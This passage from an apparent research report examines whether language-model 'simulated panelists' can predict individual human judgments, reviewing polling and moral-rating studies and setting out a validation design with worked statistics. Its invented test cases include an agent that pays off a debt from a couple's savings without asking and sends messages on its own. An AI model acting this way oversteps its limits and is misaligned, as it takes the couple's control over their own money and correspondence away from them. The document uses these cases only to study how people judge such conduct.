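Gallup, another polling company, reports a similar pattern but has the opposite commercial interest, since it is developing simulations with Simile, the firm that three of Park's team cofounded. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes simulations based on in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. The overall results were close enough to people's answers to justify more research, particularly on questions near the interview topics. Marlar and Ritter give no figures, but Gallup plans to measure how accuracy declines as questions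 get further from those topics.

Both accounts mainly cover overall results. Verasight's average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, about twice the error for the whole public. Its simulated partisans were too evenly divided, whereas those in several earlier studies followed their party too closely. This is possibly because the researchers estimated party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which may have created people whose views were less consistent than real people's.

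Pew Research Center has also run its own tests, including the one on factual knowledge described in the previous section. In Pew's *Q&A* on threats to polling, Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, says Pew does such tests only to learn about the method, not to report public opinion. She also says research has found that simulated respondents stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement.

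### How a model can match moral ratings

The best-known result on moral judgment comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3.5 examples of 16 scenarios with their human ratings, then asked it to rate 464 others from five published papers. The scenarios it rated included yelling at a server and saving someone from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.95.

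The researchers checked for signs that GPT-3.5 had memorized the scenarios and found none that would explain the result. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral ratings may be easy to predict because they depend on obvious features, such as whether someone meant to cause harm. The model did worse when considerations conflicted. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

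A correlation can be high even if the model misses most of the detail. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two models with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's on 52 of the 60. One model used only nine different scores, while the average human ratings took 57 different values.

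The scenarios make high correlations easy to get. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, selected 30 of the 464 and asked people to rate them again on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Sixteen had average ratings of 2.4 or higher, and the other 14 had averages below −1.9. A rule that gave every good act the same high score and every bad act the same low score would correlate with the published human averages at 0.99, as high as any model in the study.

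Such a rule would be useless in the hidden-debt case, where people disagree about which side of the line the assistant's help falls on.

### Changing a few words

Schröder and colleagues then changed a few words in each scenario so that it meant something quite different. They recruited 400 people and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded versions. The researchers compared these ratings with those of four language models, including Centaur, which was trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments.

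In one original scenario, a person always pays off their debts before buying things for themselves. In the reworded version, the person pays off their debts before buying food for their children. People's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.70 to 3.81:

change in people's rating = −0.32 − 2.56 = −2.88

change in the model's rating = 3.81 − 3.70 = +0.11.

The model's error therefore grew from 1.14 points to 4.13. Some other pairs show the same problem:

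| Original and change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners, changed to *rightfully* | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill *stray cats*, changed to *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| *Taking a shortcut* in a marathon in order to win, changed to *running on the course* | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

All four models reacted less than people did:

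| | Average change in rating | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

If the rule that only separates good acts from bad ones gives each scenario its original label regardless of the rewording, its correlation with people's ratings of the reworded scenarios is 0.52. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini, which was given the new text, is 0.53.

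The correlations dropped partly because the scenarios were less extreme. The standard deviation of the average human ratings fell from 2.9 to 1.3, which would reduce the correlations even if the models' errors stayed the same size. For GPT-3.5, however, this would have lowered the correlation only from 0.97 to about 0.87, and the actual correlation was 0.46.

Centaur did no better than Llama, the model it was built from. Centaur's training had improved its predictions in new psychology experiments but didn't help it detect when a small change reversed the meaning of a scenario.

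### A test with clearer scenarios

Three of the researchers behind the 2023 result replied to this criticism in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pointing out that some of the reworded scenarios hardly make sense. In one, someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in. If people don't know what to make of a scenario, it is unclear what a model should predict.

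Researchers wrote new versions of 72 moral scenarios, changing features such as the harm done, the victim's vulnerability and whether the act was intentional. A sample of 727 Americans rated the old and new versions. The four models' ratings correlated with the average human ratings at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones. The models' average error was 0.08 points larger on the new scenarios, a difference that chance could explain.

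This is good evidence against the claim that language models can handle only familiar moral scenarios. Both studies included GPT-4o-mini, so the better result doesn't come only from newer models. But as in 2023, the correlations reflect average ratings on a wide scale. And a small increase in error is most informative for pairs where people's ratings changed a lot, because a model that ignores a rewording is still almost as accurate if people's ratings barely change.

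Dillion and colleagues also reanalyzed Schröder's scenarios with their four models, which included GPT-5. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. Adjusting for how confusing people found each version reduced this gap to 0.63. Also adjusting for how much people's ratings varied reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

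The gap may still exist. With only 30 pairs, the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, which includes a gap as large as the original one.

It is also unclear that the variation in people's ratings should be removed. The researchers argue that varied ratings make the human average less precise, but this effect is small. In Schröder's study, about 187 people rated each version. Their ratings of the parent who pays debts before buying food had a standard deviation of 2.34, so the standard error of the average was

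2.34 / √187 = 0.17.

An error of 0.17 is too small to explain why the model was off by 4.13. Ratings of this scenario probably varied because people disagreed about it, and disagreement is the main reason to consult a panel. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out that models do worse on contested scenarios.

Their study also includes a harder test, based on an international survey about family and gender roles in 32 countries. The survey results came out in August 2025, after the models' training data ended. For 36 questions, the correlation between the predicted and real average answers over all countries was 0.68 for GPT-4.1 and 0.52 for Llama 3.3 70B. When Llama predicted individual people's answers from their demographics, the correlation was 0.28, and even that was partly because some questions get high answers from everyone.

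The models' confidence didn't reliably show when they were wrong. GPT-5's confidence in its moral ratings had almost no correlation with its error (−0.02). It was much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing (0.81). A developer could use a model to find badly worded cases before showing them to a panel, but shouldn't rely on its confidence to decide which cases the panel can skip.

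### Four reasons for success on familiar questions

A simulation can do well on familiar questions for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| Reason for success | Test |
|---|---|
| The model remembers published results | Compare old questions with new ones that are equally partisan and equally close to the person's record |
| Party or ideology predicts the answer | Use party and ideology alone as a baseline, then check how well the simulation distinguishes people within a party |
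| The person's record contains closely related answers | Remove those answers and see how much accuracy falls |
| The wording is close to that of known questions | Change a few words that reverse the meaning, and separately change many words while keeping the meaning |

Verasight's results point most clearly to party as the reason simulations do well on some questions. So do the results for the Columbia twins, which predicted people's support for policies much better than their other answers. But presidential approval is both highly partisan and heavily polled, so a simulation could do well on it by using party or by repeating polls from its training data. A new partisan question helps separate these explanations. The Iran question suggests that a simulation can do fairly well without having seen the results, but one question is little evidence.

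Gallup's results fit the third explanation, because a long interview about a topic is likely to contain answers related to new questions on that topic. They also fit the other explanations, since Gallup may have chosen topics that are widely polled or partisan. Removing the relevant parts of the interviews would show how much those parts contributed.

Similar wording can help in two ways. A question may resemble text from the model's training, which is how Schröder and colleagues explain their results, or it may resemble a question the same person has already answered. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested the second possibility in *LLMs as survey respondents* by comparing three recent language models with a simple method based on sentence similarity.

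Suppose a person agrees that they plan to use an automated car once it becomes available, and we want to predict whether they intend to use one in the future. The method writes each possible answer as a sentence, such as "I agree that I intend to use an automated car", and converts it into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. It then chooses the answer whose sentence is most similar to one the person has already endorsed. It uses no other information about the person and does no further reasoning.

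Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl tested each method on a published survey about automated cars and an unpublished one about light electric vehicles. They gave the method 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and had it predict the rest. They scored the predictions with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. With half the answers known, the better version of the similarity method scored 0.41 on the published survey and 0.38 on the unpublished one.

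The language models always beat this method on the published survey. On the unpublished survey, none of them clearly beat it when they had only 20% of the answers, or about four per person. With half the answers, two of the three did.

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest that the models may have seen the published data in training. But the surveys also had different topics and participants, and people have written much more about automated cars than about light electric vehicles. A better comparison would give the models published and unpublished questions on the same topic, answered by the same people.

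The baseline is still useful because it takes almost no compute to run. If a simulated panelist can't beat it, the tester has no evidence that the language model adds anything beyond matching similar sentences. A panelist that beats it might still miss a small but important change in a case, so testers also need reworded pairs.

In one version of the hidden-debt case, the user could hide a birthday present from their spouse instead of a debt. Most of the words would stay the same, but few people would object. Another version could keep the debt but describe it in completely different words, which should leave the verdict about the same. If the same panelists judge all three versions, ideally some weeks apart so that they don't just repeat their earlier answers, the tester can check whether each person's simulation changes its answer when that person does, which can't be seen in average ratings.

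## Public judgments about how AI systems should behave

The studies so far covered people's views on politics, products, transplants and moral scenarios, but hardly ever on AI. No published study appears to have tested whether a simulated panelist can predict a particular person's judgment of a new case about how an AI should behave. The closest studies predict either groups' answers to questions about AI or individuals' views on other topics.

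### Predicting a group's view of bonds with chatbots

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public input on AI, runs regular surveys called *Global Dialogues*. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and responding to each other's views. Some questions recur in every round to track trends, and others come from AI companies, governments and researchers. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) lists seven rounds with 971 to 1,280 participants each, from roughly 55 to 65 countries.

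*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* describes how the organization uses these answers to test language models. The model receives a group's demographic profile and the group's answers to some questions, then predicts how the group answered another. In the published example, the group is urban American women aged 18 to 25. The model is shown that 70% of them found emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable and that 40% were neutral about bonds with fictional characters. It then predicts what percentage chose each possible answer when asked how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with an AI chatbot. The tester compares the predicted percentages with the real ones.

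The framework aims to show whether a model predicts a group's opinions accurately, whether its predictions improve when it learns more about the group, and whether it does equally well for different populations.

None of this tests a simulated panelist, because the model never predicts what any one of these women said. The Collective Intelligence Project hopes the framework will help people judge whether a model is a reliable proxy for their own interests, but even if the model scored perfectly for the group, Ana wouldn't know whether it could represent her.

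The chatbot question also closely resembles the two questions the model has seen. All three ask about the same kind of bond and differ only in its object, much like the questions in a survey battery. A fair baseline would use the group's answers about fictional characters as predictions for the chatbot question. A tester could do the same for any new question that has a similar earlier one.

Copying the answer to a similar question can fail badly, though. According to Zarinah Agnew, the organization's research director, 56.6% of participants trust AI chatbots but only 34.6% trust AI companies, so using the second figure to predict the first would be off by 22 points. Pairs like this would make a good test, because the model would have to predict different answers to similar questions.

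The example concerns what people may do rather than what the chatbot should do, so it isn't quite a case about AI conduct either. Someone may see nothing wrong with becoming attached to a chatbot but still object if the chatbot says it will be lonely when the user logs off.

The organization hasn't specified how it measures the distance between predicted and real answers. Its description of the framework includes plans for a leaderboard but no results. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reported that the organization was presenting the framework in a series of posts instead of a technical paper. WAPOR, an association of public opinion researchers, announced a webinar about the framework for February 2026.

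Whatever measure the framework uses, small groups will be a problem. With 1,000 participants from 60 countries, the average country has 17. Suppose the five possible answers to a question are equally common in a country and a model predicts exactly that. In a random sample of *n* people, chance alone produces an expected total variation distance of roughly

½ × 5 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / (π × *n*)) = 0.8 / √*n*.

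This noise is 0.025 for 1,000 people but 0.19 for 17, so even a perfect model would seem to represent small countries much worse than the world as a whole. To compare groups fairly, the tester has to measure the noise for each one, for example by checking how closely two random halves of the group agree.

The participants may also differ from the populations they come from. *The Global Representativeness Index* compares the samples with the world's population on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The samples score over 0.97 for gender and about 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, since 1,000 people can't cover thousands of combinations. But a model could predict the participants well and still misjudge the groups they are supposed to represent.

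The prompt leaves out the results of the question about chatbots, but later models may have trained on them because the organization publishes its data. Registering predictions before each new round would solve this problem.

### Predicting how 100 people rate statements

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) comes closer to what a simulated panelist has to do. Its method is meant to find a few statements that together represent a whole group's views. To do this, it has to predict how much each person would agree with statements they haven't seen, so the researchers tested those predictions separately. The current version of the study is about abortion, not AI.

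The researchers asked 100 US residents to describe their views at length and to rate how well each of five statements captured them, on a scale from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). GPT-4o predicted a person's rating of one statement from their written answers, their ratings of the other four, and the reasons they gave. The researchers did this for every person and statement, which gave 500 predictions.

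The average error was 0.93 points. The researchers also took pairs of predictions whose real ratings differed and checked whether the model had put them in the right order:

| Pairs compared | Correct order |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 86.7% |
| Two people rating the same statement | 83.3% |
| One person rating two statements | 87.4% |

The second row matters most for simulated panelists. If the model had only known which statements were popular, it would have predicted the same rating for everyone and scored 50% there. The Columbia twins did much worse at telling people apart. Their average correlation within an item was 0.20, and for normally distributed answers a correlation *r* means that the share of pairs in the right order is

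½ + arcsin(*r*) / π,

or 56% for *r* = 0.20. The comparison is rough, because leaving out tied ratings makes the abortion test easier, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points.

The information the model received probably explains more of the result. Each person had just written about abortion and rated four other statements about it, and someone who strongly agrees with one position usually rejects the opposite one. A simple regression on the other four ratings might have done well too, but the researchers didn't report one. The result therefore supports using simulated panelists for new statements on a subject the person has already discussed in depth. It also fits the evidence from the Columbia twins that a record's relevance matters more than its length.

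Organizations already use predictions of this kind in public consultations on Remesh, the platform that hosts Global Dialogues. Participants write responses to a question, and *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that machine learning models predict how much each participant agrees with every response. Other participants have already judged these responses, so the models fill in missing judgments rather than predict judgments about new cases. Testers who score a simulation against these agreement figures may be comparing it with another model's predictions, so they should use only the votes that people actually cast.

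### Data that would allow an individual test

In OpenAI's public-input study, a model ranked the same replies that participants had ranked, using only the Model Spec as its guide. This gave one prediction for all participants, who agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A simulated panelist should have to predict people's judgments better than such a ranking does, since a developer can produce one for any new case without knowing anything about the panel.

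In the follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues, scores based on criteria that participants had written put two replies in the same order as the crowd's average ranking about 75% of the time, but matched individual participants' rankings only a little over 60% of the time. Some gap is expected, because if 65% of people prefer one reply to another, a score that picks the more popular reply is right about the crowd but wrong about 35% of its members. The 60% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 80%, because OpenAI wrote its replies to reflect different opinions, while the follow-up compared a popular reply with two rewritten versions of it.

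Researchers could test simulated panelists on the same data, since OpenAI has released the rankings. They could give a model most of a person's rankings and the criteria that person wrote, then have it predict how the person ranked the replies to the remaining prompts. Two other datasets contain individuals' judgments of AI behavior. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences between model replies from people in five countries, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asked people to judge how AI agents handled private information.

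| Data | People | Typical amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's panel | about 1,000 | 5 to 20 prompts |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 | 26 conversations |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 599 | 6 cases |

*PrivacyAlign* is the closest to the case of the couple's savings because it concerns agents, but it has the least information about each person. It limited each annotator to six cases in order to include a wider range of people. That makes sense for training an agent, but it leaves only five judgments from which to predict the sixth. Annotators could also revise their answers after reading an AI-generated comparison of the two replies. A tester should use the original answers if the dataset includes them, since opinions influenced by one language model may be easier for another to predict.

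Preferences between replies have another weakness as a measure of values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations about values and controversial topics in PRISM, an earlier collection of people's preferences between model replies. People explicitly gave a reply's values as their reason for preferring it in only 11.4% of the feedback, and general quality mattered more. This share didn't rise steadily as the two replies' values grew further apart. People may not mention every reason, so values could matter more often than this suggests. Even so, a model might predict many of Ben's choices just by learning that he likes short, clear replies, which wouldn't help in a new case where the short, clear reply deceives his spouse.

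### Breaking an association

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models learn when a person's choices have two possible explanations. In the paper's example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of them happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's values will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned to match the specialty will recommend family doctors.

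The benchmark is designed to create such coincidences. An invented user repeatedly chooses between two AI products. The preferred product always combines one value, such as avoiding harm, with a superficial feature, such as formal language. The other combines a different value, such as justice, with informal language. After up to 40 choices, the researchers swap the features, so the product that avoids harm uses informal language and the just one uses formal language. The model then has to predict which product the user will choose.

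The main measure is the share of predictions that follow the value instead of the superficial feature. Random choice would score 0.50. Nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 0.30, and all scored below 0.50. More examples didn't help, which makes sense because each fitted the value and the feature equally well. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 0.33.

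The researchers checked the materials with human participants. When participants knew which value a user preferred, they predicted that the user would choose the matching product in 91% of 200 trials. In another check, they correctly identified each product's combination of value and feature in 98% of 210 trials. The models' low scores are therefore unlikely to come from badly written options. The models also did well when told which values the options embodied, so their main difficulty seems to have been inferring the value from the choices.

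However, people never did the models' task of working out from ambiguous choices whether a user cared about harm or formality, so we don't know how often they would have chosen the value. The invented users provide no correct answer either, because their past choices fit both explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. The 0.30 is best read as a tendency to follow surface features when nothing else distinguishes the two explanations, not as a 70% error rate. This tendency may differ in newer models.

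For a simulated panelist, real people can supply the correct answer. Suppose that Ana and Ben have judged many cases in which an assistant either did what its user asked or refused. Both approved when it did and disapproved when it didn't. But Ana cares about the user staying in control, while Ben cares about problems getting solved. Their records are identical until a case separates the two concerns:

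| What the AI does | User in control | Problem solved | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words the message about the debt as the user asked | yes | yes | approves | approves |
| Refuses, and the user is left without a message | no | no | disapproves | disapproves |
| Pays off the debt from the couple's savings without asking | no | yes | disapproves | approves |
| Waits for permission, as instructed, and misses the payment deadline | yes | no | approves | disapproves |

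The first two rows resemble most chatbot cases, because a chatbot does little that its user hasn't requested. The last two become possible once an agent can act on its own, so a random sample of chatbot cases might contain almost none like them. If the two concerns agree in 95% of the cases, a model that attributes the wrong one to Ana can score 95% on that sample and still be wrong about her in every case where they conflict.

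No model could distinguish Ana from Ben using only the first two rows, so a model may fail on the last two because the record lacks the information it needs. The developer can fix this by including a few cases at the panel's first meeting where the concerns lead to different judgments. The developer can then test the model on new cases that separate the same concerns in another setting, such as an agent that cancels a user's medical appointment.

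### Changing the system people react to

A second way to build an out-of-distribution case is to change how the AI system behaves. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) did this with simulations of people shopping for clothes. In the study, 897 participants had 4,146 conversations, each with one of two AI shopping assistants. One assistant was helpful. The researchers told the other to misunderstand requests subtly and dwell on irrelevant details, and they made its product search worse. As intended, reported satisfaction was lower with the bad assistant (0.23 against 0.38), and frustration was higher (0.16 against 0.06).

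The researchers then built simulated shoppers using only conversations with the good assistant, and had them talk to the bad one. They call this counterfactual validation because it tests predictions of how people would react to a system that behaves differently from the one in the data. A good simulation should change its behavior the way people do.

The researchers built one simulation by fine-tuning a Gemini model on the human conversations, and another by giving the model the three most similar conversations as examples. Both reacted to the bad assistant much as people did, showing more frustration, asking more questions and accepting fewer recommendations. They came closer to people than a simulation given only written instructions. The simulation with examples also adapted when the researchers reversed the test and went from the bad assistant to the good one.

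This is encouraging evidence that data about one system can help predict reactions to another. But Meshi and colleagues tested only one kind of bad assistant in one setting, and almost any customer would be annoyed by it. Reactions to an agent that moves a couple's savings are harder to predict because people will disagree about whether it did anything wrong. A trained classifier could also still distinguish simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy.

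The study compared simulated and real shoppers as populations, not one by one. Its design might support an individual comparison, since each participant had four tasks and each task had a 20% chance of going to the bad assistant. The probability that a participant met both assistants is therefore

1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ = 59%.

For these people, a researcher could check whether those who became most frustrated were also the ones whose simulations did.

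That would require the participants' own ratings, because outsiders are poor at guessing them. Shoppers' ratings of their own satisfaction had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with human readers' ratings and 0.17 with a language model's. The readers and the model agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. Agreement between a simulation and an outside judge is therefore weak evidence about what the person would have thought. This also limits the study's results, since it used a language model to judge how frustrated the simulated shoppers were.

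### New versions of the hidden-debt case

A developer can apply both methods to the hidden debt by varying how independently the AI acts, how much is at stake and who is harmed:

| Feature | Familiar version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | An assistant words the message the user asked for | An agent that manages the user's email writes and sends the message by itself |
| Stakes | A $300 credit card bill | A loan that could cost the couple their home |
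| Who is harmed | The spouse | A friend who is about to lend the couple money |

Combining these features gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. If a researcher puts a random six in training, the model will have seen every feature, and the other two will be new only as combinations. To test a difference in kind, the researcher should train on the four versions with an assistant and test on the four with an agent. The reverse split would show whether judgments of agents help predict judgments of assistants. (A reworded version of the original case, as in the earlier moral scenarios, is also useful as a check that the model isn't reacting to incidental details.)

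Varying the features independently can also separate explanations for a person's judgments. If large debts always harm the spouse and small ones always harm a friend, a researcher can't tell whether Chloe objects to the size of the debt or to the harm to the spouse. Using all eight versions avoids this problem because each level of one feature appears equally often with each level of the others. The same design lets a researcher link two features in the training cases and break that link in the test cases.

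The comparison should look at how each person's judgment changes, as well as at the judgments themselves. In this invented example, people rate how acceptable the AI's behavior is from 0 to 100:

| | Assistant words the message | Agent sends it by itself | Real change | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 60 | −10 | −30 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | −30 | −30 |
| Chloe | 50 | 0 | −50 | −30 |
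| Average | 53 | 23 | −30 | −30 |

The simulation predicts the average change perfectly and would pass a test like the one with the shopping assistants. But it treats autonomy as equally important to everyone, when some people value it more than others.

Real people also have to judge the new versions, preferably in random order and with other cases in between. Someone who sees the two versions back to back may guess that the study is about autonomy and exaggerate how much autonomy matters.

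### Opinions that haven't settled

Most people have a view about keeping secrets from a spouse, even if they find a particular case difficult. Far fewer have probably thought about how an AI agent should treat the partner who didn't set it up. Those who haven't may form an opinion on the spot, based on whichever detail they notice first, and their opinion may change if they notice a different detail a week later.

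This makes prediction harder. A language model's training text contains many arguments about honesty in marriage but probably far fewer about AI agents with access to joint accounts. A panelist's record may also contain nothing relevant. Some people may not yet have a stable view to predict, however much information the model has about them.

The last problem reduces how much any model can gain by knowing the individual. Suppose that a case has two possible answers, that a share *u* of people choose at random, and that everyone else has a firm opinion. If 70% of those with a firm opinion disapprove, then

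highest possible accuracy = (1 − *u*) + *u* / 2

accuracy of always predicting "disapprove" = (1 − *u*) × 0.7 + *u* / 2

room for improvement = (1 − *u*) × 0.3.

A simulated panelist could improve on always guessing the most common answer by 30 points if *u* = 0, but by only 18 points, from 62% to 80%, if *u* = 40%. A tester who didn't know that opinions were unsettled would blame the simulation for the smaller improvement.

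Real people's unsettled answers won't be perfectly random. If many people react to the same news story or the same phrase in the case, their answers will all move in one direction, and a developer may mistake a temporary reaction for the public's view. Judging cases can also change opinions. After 20 cases about agents, a panelist may have developed a principle they didn't have at the start, and a simulation built from their first few answers will lack it.

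OpenAI acknowledges a related limitation of its study, in which participants judged differences between replies in isolation, without weighing principles against each other. It recommends giving people more context and time to deliberate, which may produce firmer opinions.

A developer can retest panelists, offer a "not sure" option, and ask how confident they are. The developer can then report the simulation's accuracy separately for people who gave the same answer both times and for those who changed it. If most people waver on a case, it would be premature to treat either the panel's first verdict or the simulation's prediction as what the public wants.

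## A validation study worked through with numbers

A team at a developer of AI agents could test simulated panelists on AI-conduct cases with 500 people and 200 cases. All figures in this example, including the results and costs, are invented.

### Decisions before anyone answers

The team starts by writing down what the simulations are for. The developer wants a standing panel of 400 people, and wants to predict which of them would object when the developer's agents do something the panel has never considered. It would also like to predict what people outside the panel would say about cases the panel has already judged. These two predictions fall in different cells of the grid, so the team needs a separate result for each.

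The 200 cases form 100 families of two. Hiding a debt from a spouse and hiding a gambling loss belong to one family. An agent that moves a couple's savings and an agent that changes their electricity supplier, both without asking, belong to another. The team draws 50 families at random for training and reserves the other 50, so that no reserved case has a near-duplicate in the training data. It also recruits 500 people, assigns 400 of them to the panel at random and holds out the other 100. The study then has six steps:

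1. Everyone fills in a questionnaire about their values and their experience with AI. Each panel member also judges 16 cases from the training families as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The team builds a simulation of each person from the questionnaire and, for panel members, their 16 judgments. The model can also learn from all 6,400 judgments together.
3. The team registers a prediction for every answer it will score, along with the baselines and the pass mark.
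4. Panel members judge 4 more cases from the training families and 20 from the reserved ones. The new people judge 20 of each.
5. Four weeks later, 100 panel members judge 20 of their cases again, which shows how much people waver.
6. A year later, the panel judges ten anchor cases again, which shows whether the simulations have gone out of date.

The fourth step produces these numbers of answers to score:

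| | Training families | Reserved families |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| New people | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The main baseline is the most common answer that other people gave to the case. To pass, the simulations have to beat it by at least 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the gain has to exclude zero. The team chose 5 points because it didn't think a smaller gain would justify keeping detailed records about people. It also registered a secondary baseline, the same language model with no information from the panel.

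### Why 10,000 answers can be a small sample

For each answer, the gain is 1 if only the simulation is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The study's result is the average gain, and its uncertainty has three sources. The model may do better on some people than on others, it may do better on some cases than on others, and the rest of the variation is specific to one person's answer to one case. If everyone judges every case,

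sampling variance = person variance / people + case variance / cases + residual variance / (people × cases).

The standard error is the square root of this. Suppose that a pilot study gives variances of 0.01 for people, 0.04 for cases and 0.20 for the residual. With 1,000 people and 10 cases,

sampling variance = 0.01 / 1,000 + 0.04 / 10 + 0.20 / 10,000 = 0.00403,

so the standard error is 0.063, or 6.3 points. Nearly all of it comes from the cases. The next table compares three ways of collecting 10,000 answers. Its last column gives the chance that a model with no real advantage would still appear to gain 5 points.

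| Design | Standard error | If all answers were independent | Chance of a false 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, 10 cases | 6.3 points | 0.5 points | 22% |
| 400 people, 25 cases | 4.1 points | 0.5 points | 11% |
| 100 people, 100 cases | 2.3 points | 0.5 points | 1% |

The third column shows the standard error the team would get by wrongly treating every answer as a separate test. The three variances add up to 0.25, and √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. This is too small because a case that happens to suit the model raises the score on 1,000 answers at once, and the other 9 cases are too few to cancel that out. In the first design, a team that relied on the 0.5 figure would conclude that a useless model was significantly better than the baseline 44% of the time, when the rate should be 2.5%.

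Psychologists have long had this problem with experiments in which people respond to words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend treating both the participants and the things they respond to as samples, and suspect that many findings fail to replicate because researchers treated only the participants that way. When researchers make this mistake, recruiting more people can push the rate of false positives toward 100%, according to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one hardly changes. With 10 cases, the real standard error would still be 6.3 points even with a million people.

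Simulations can produce any number of answers, which makes it easy to overlook how few human studies those answers are compared with. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) ran 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and prompt, but compared them with the findings of only 12 human studies. As they point out, their standard errors cover only the variation among the simulated answers, so they don't show how the scores might change with 12 other studies.

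Fortunately, nobody has to judge 100 cases. If 1,000 people each judge 10 cases from a pool of 100, there are still 10,000 answers, and the standard error is

√(0.01 / 1,000 + 0.04 / 100 + 0.20 / 10,000) = 2.1 points.

This is slightly better than having 100 people judge all 100 cases, and far less tiring for them, so each person in the worked study sees only 20 of the 100 reserved cases.

Families complicate the calculation, because a model that misjudges one case about an agent spending money will probably misjudge the other one too. Suppose that half of the case variance, 0.02, is common to a whole family. For the panel members and the reserved families, the standard error is then

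√(0.02 / 50 + 0.02 / 100 + 0.20 / 8,000) = 2.5 points.

The calculation has no term for people because the 400 members are the whole panel and the claim covers only them. Similarly, claims about the 100 training cases alone need no case terms. If the team had reserved 10 families of 10 cases instead of 50 families of two, the standard error would have been 4.7 points with the same number of cases. So writing a couple of cases about each of many subjects is better than writing many cases about a few.

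With real data, the team doesn't need to know the variances to calculate an interval. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) describes a method that randomly draws people and cases separately, both with replacement, and keeps the drawn people's answers to the drawn cases. If Ben comes up twice and the hidden-debt case three times, his answer to it counts six times. The team recalculates the gain for thousands of draws and looks at how much it varies. For reserved families, it should draw whole families instead of single cases. The resulting intervals tend to be a little too wide, according to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), but no resampling method gets them exactly right for this kind of data.

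### New people pass and new families fail

Suppose that the results are as follows:

| | Most common answer | Simulated panelists | Gain (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members, training families | 70% | 79% | 9 | 1.1 | 7 to 11 | pass |
| New people, training families | 70% | 77% | 7 | 1.4 | 4 to 10 | pass |
| Panel members, reserved families | 70% | 71% | 1 | 2.5 | −4 to 6 | fail |
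| New people, reserved families | 70% | 70% | 0 | 2.8 | −6 to 6 | fail |

The developer can claim that, on the 100 training cases, the simulations predict the judgments of people outside the panel who were recruited in the same way 7 points more accurately than the most common answer does. If only six of the 100 new people were over 70, the result is very weak evidence about that age group, which may be the one the developer most wants to add.

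It can't claim that the simulations can stand in for panel members when its agents do something new. That use was the main reason for building them, and the good results on the training families don't make up for failing at it. The retest helps rule out the explanation that the simulations failed because people had no settled view of the new cases. If people gave the same answer again 84% of the time on the training families and 83% on the reserved ones, their views were about equally stable on both.

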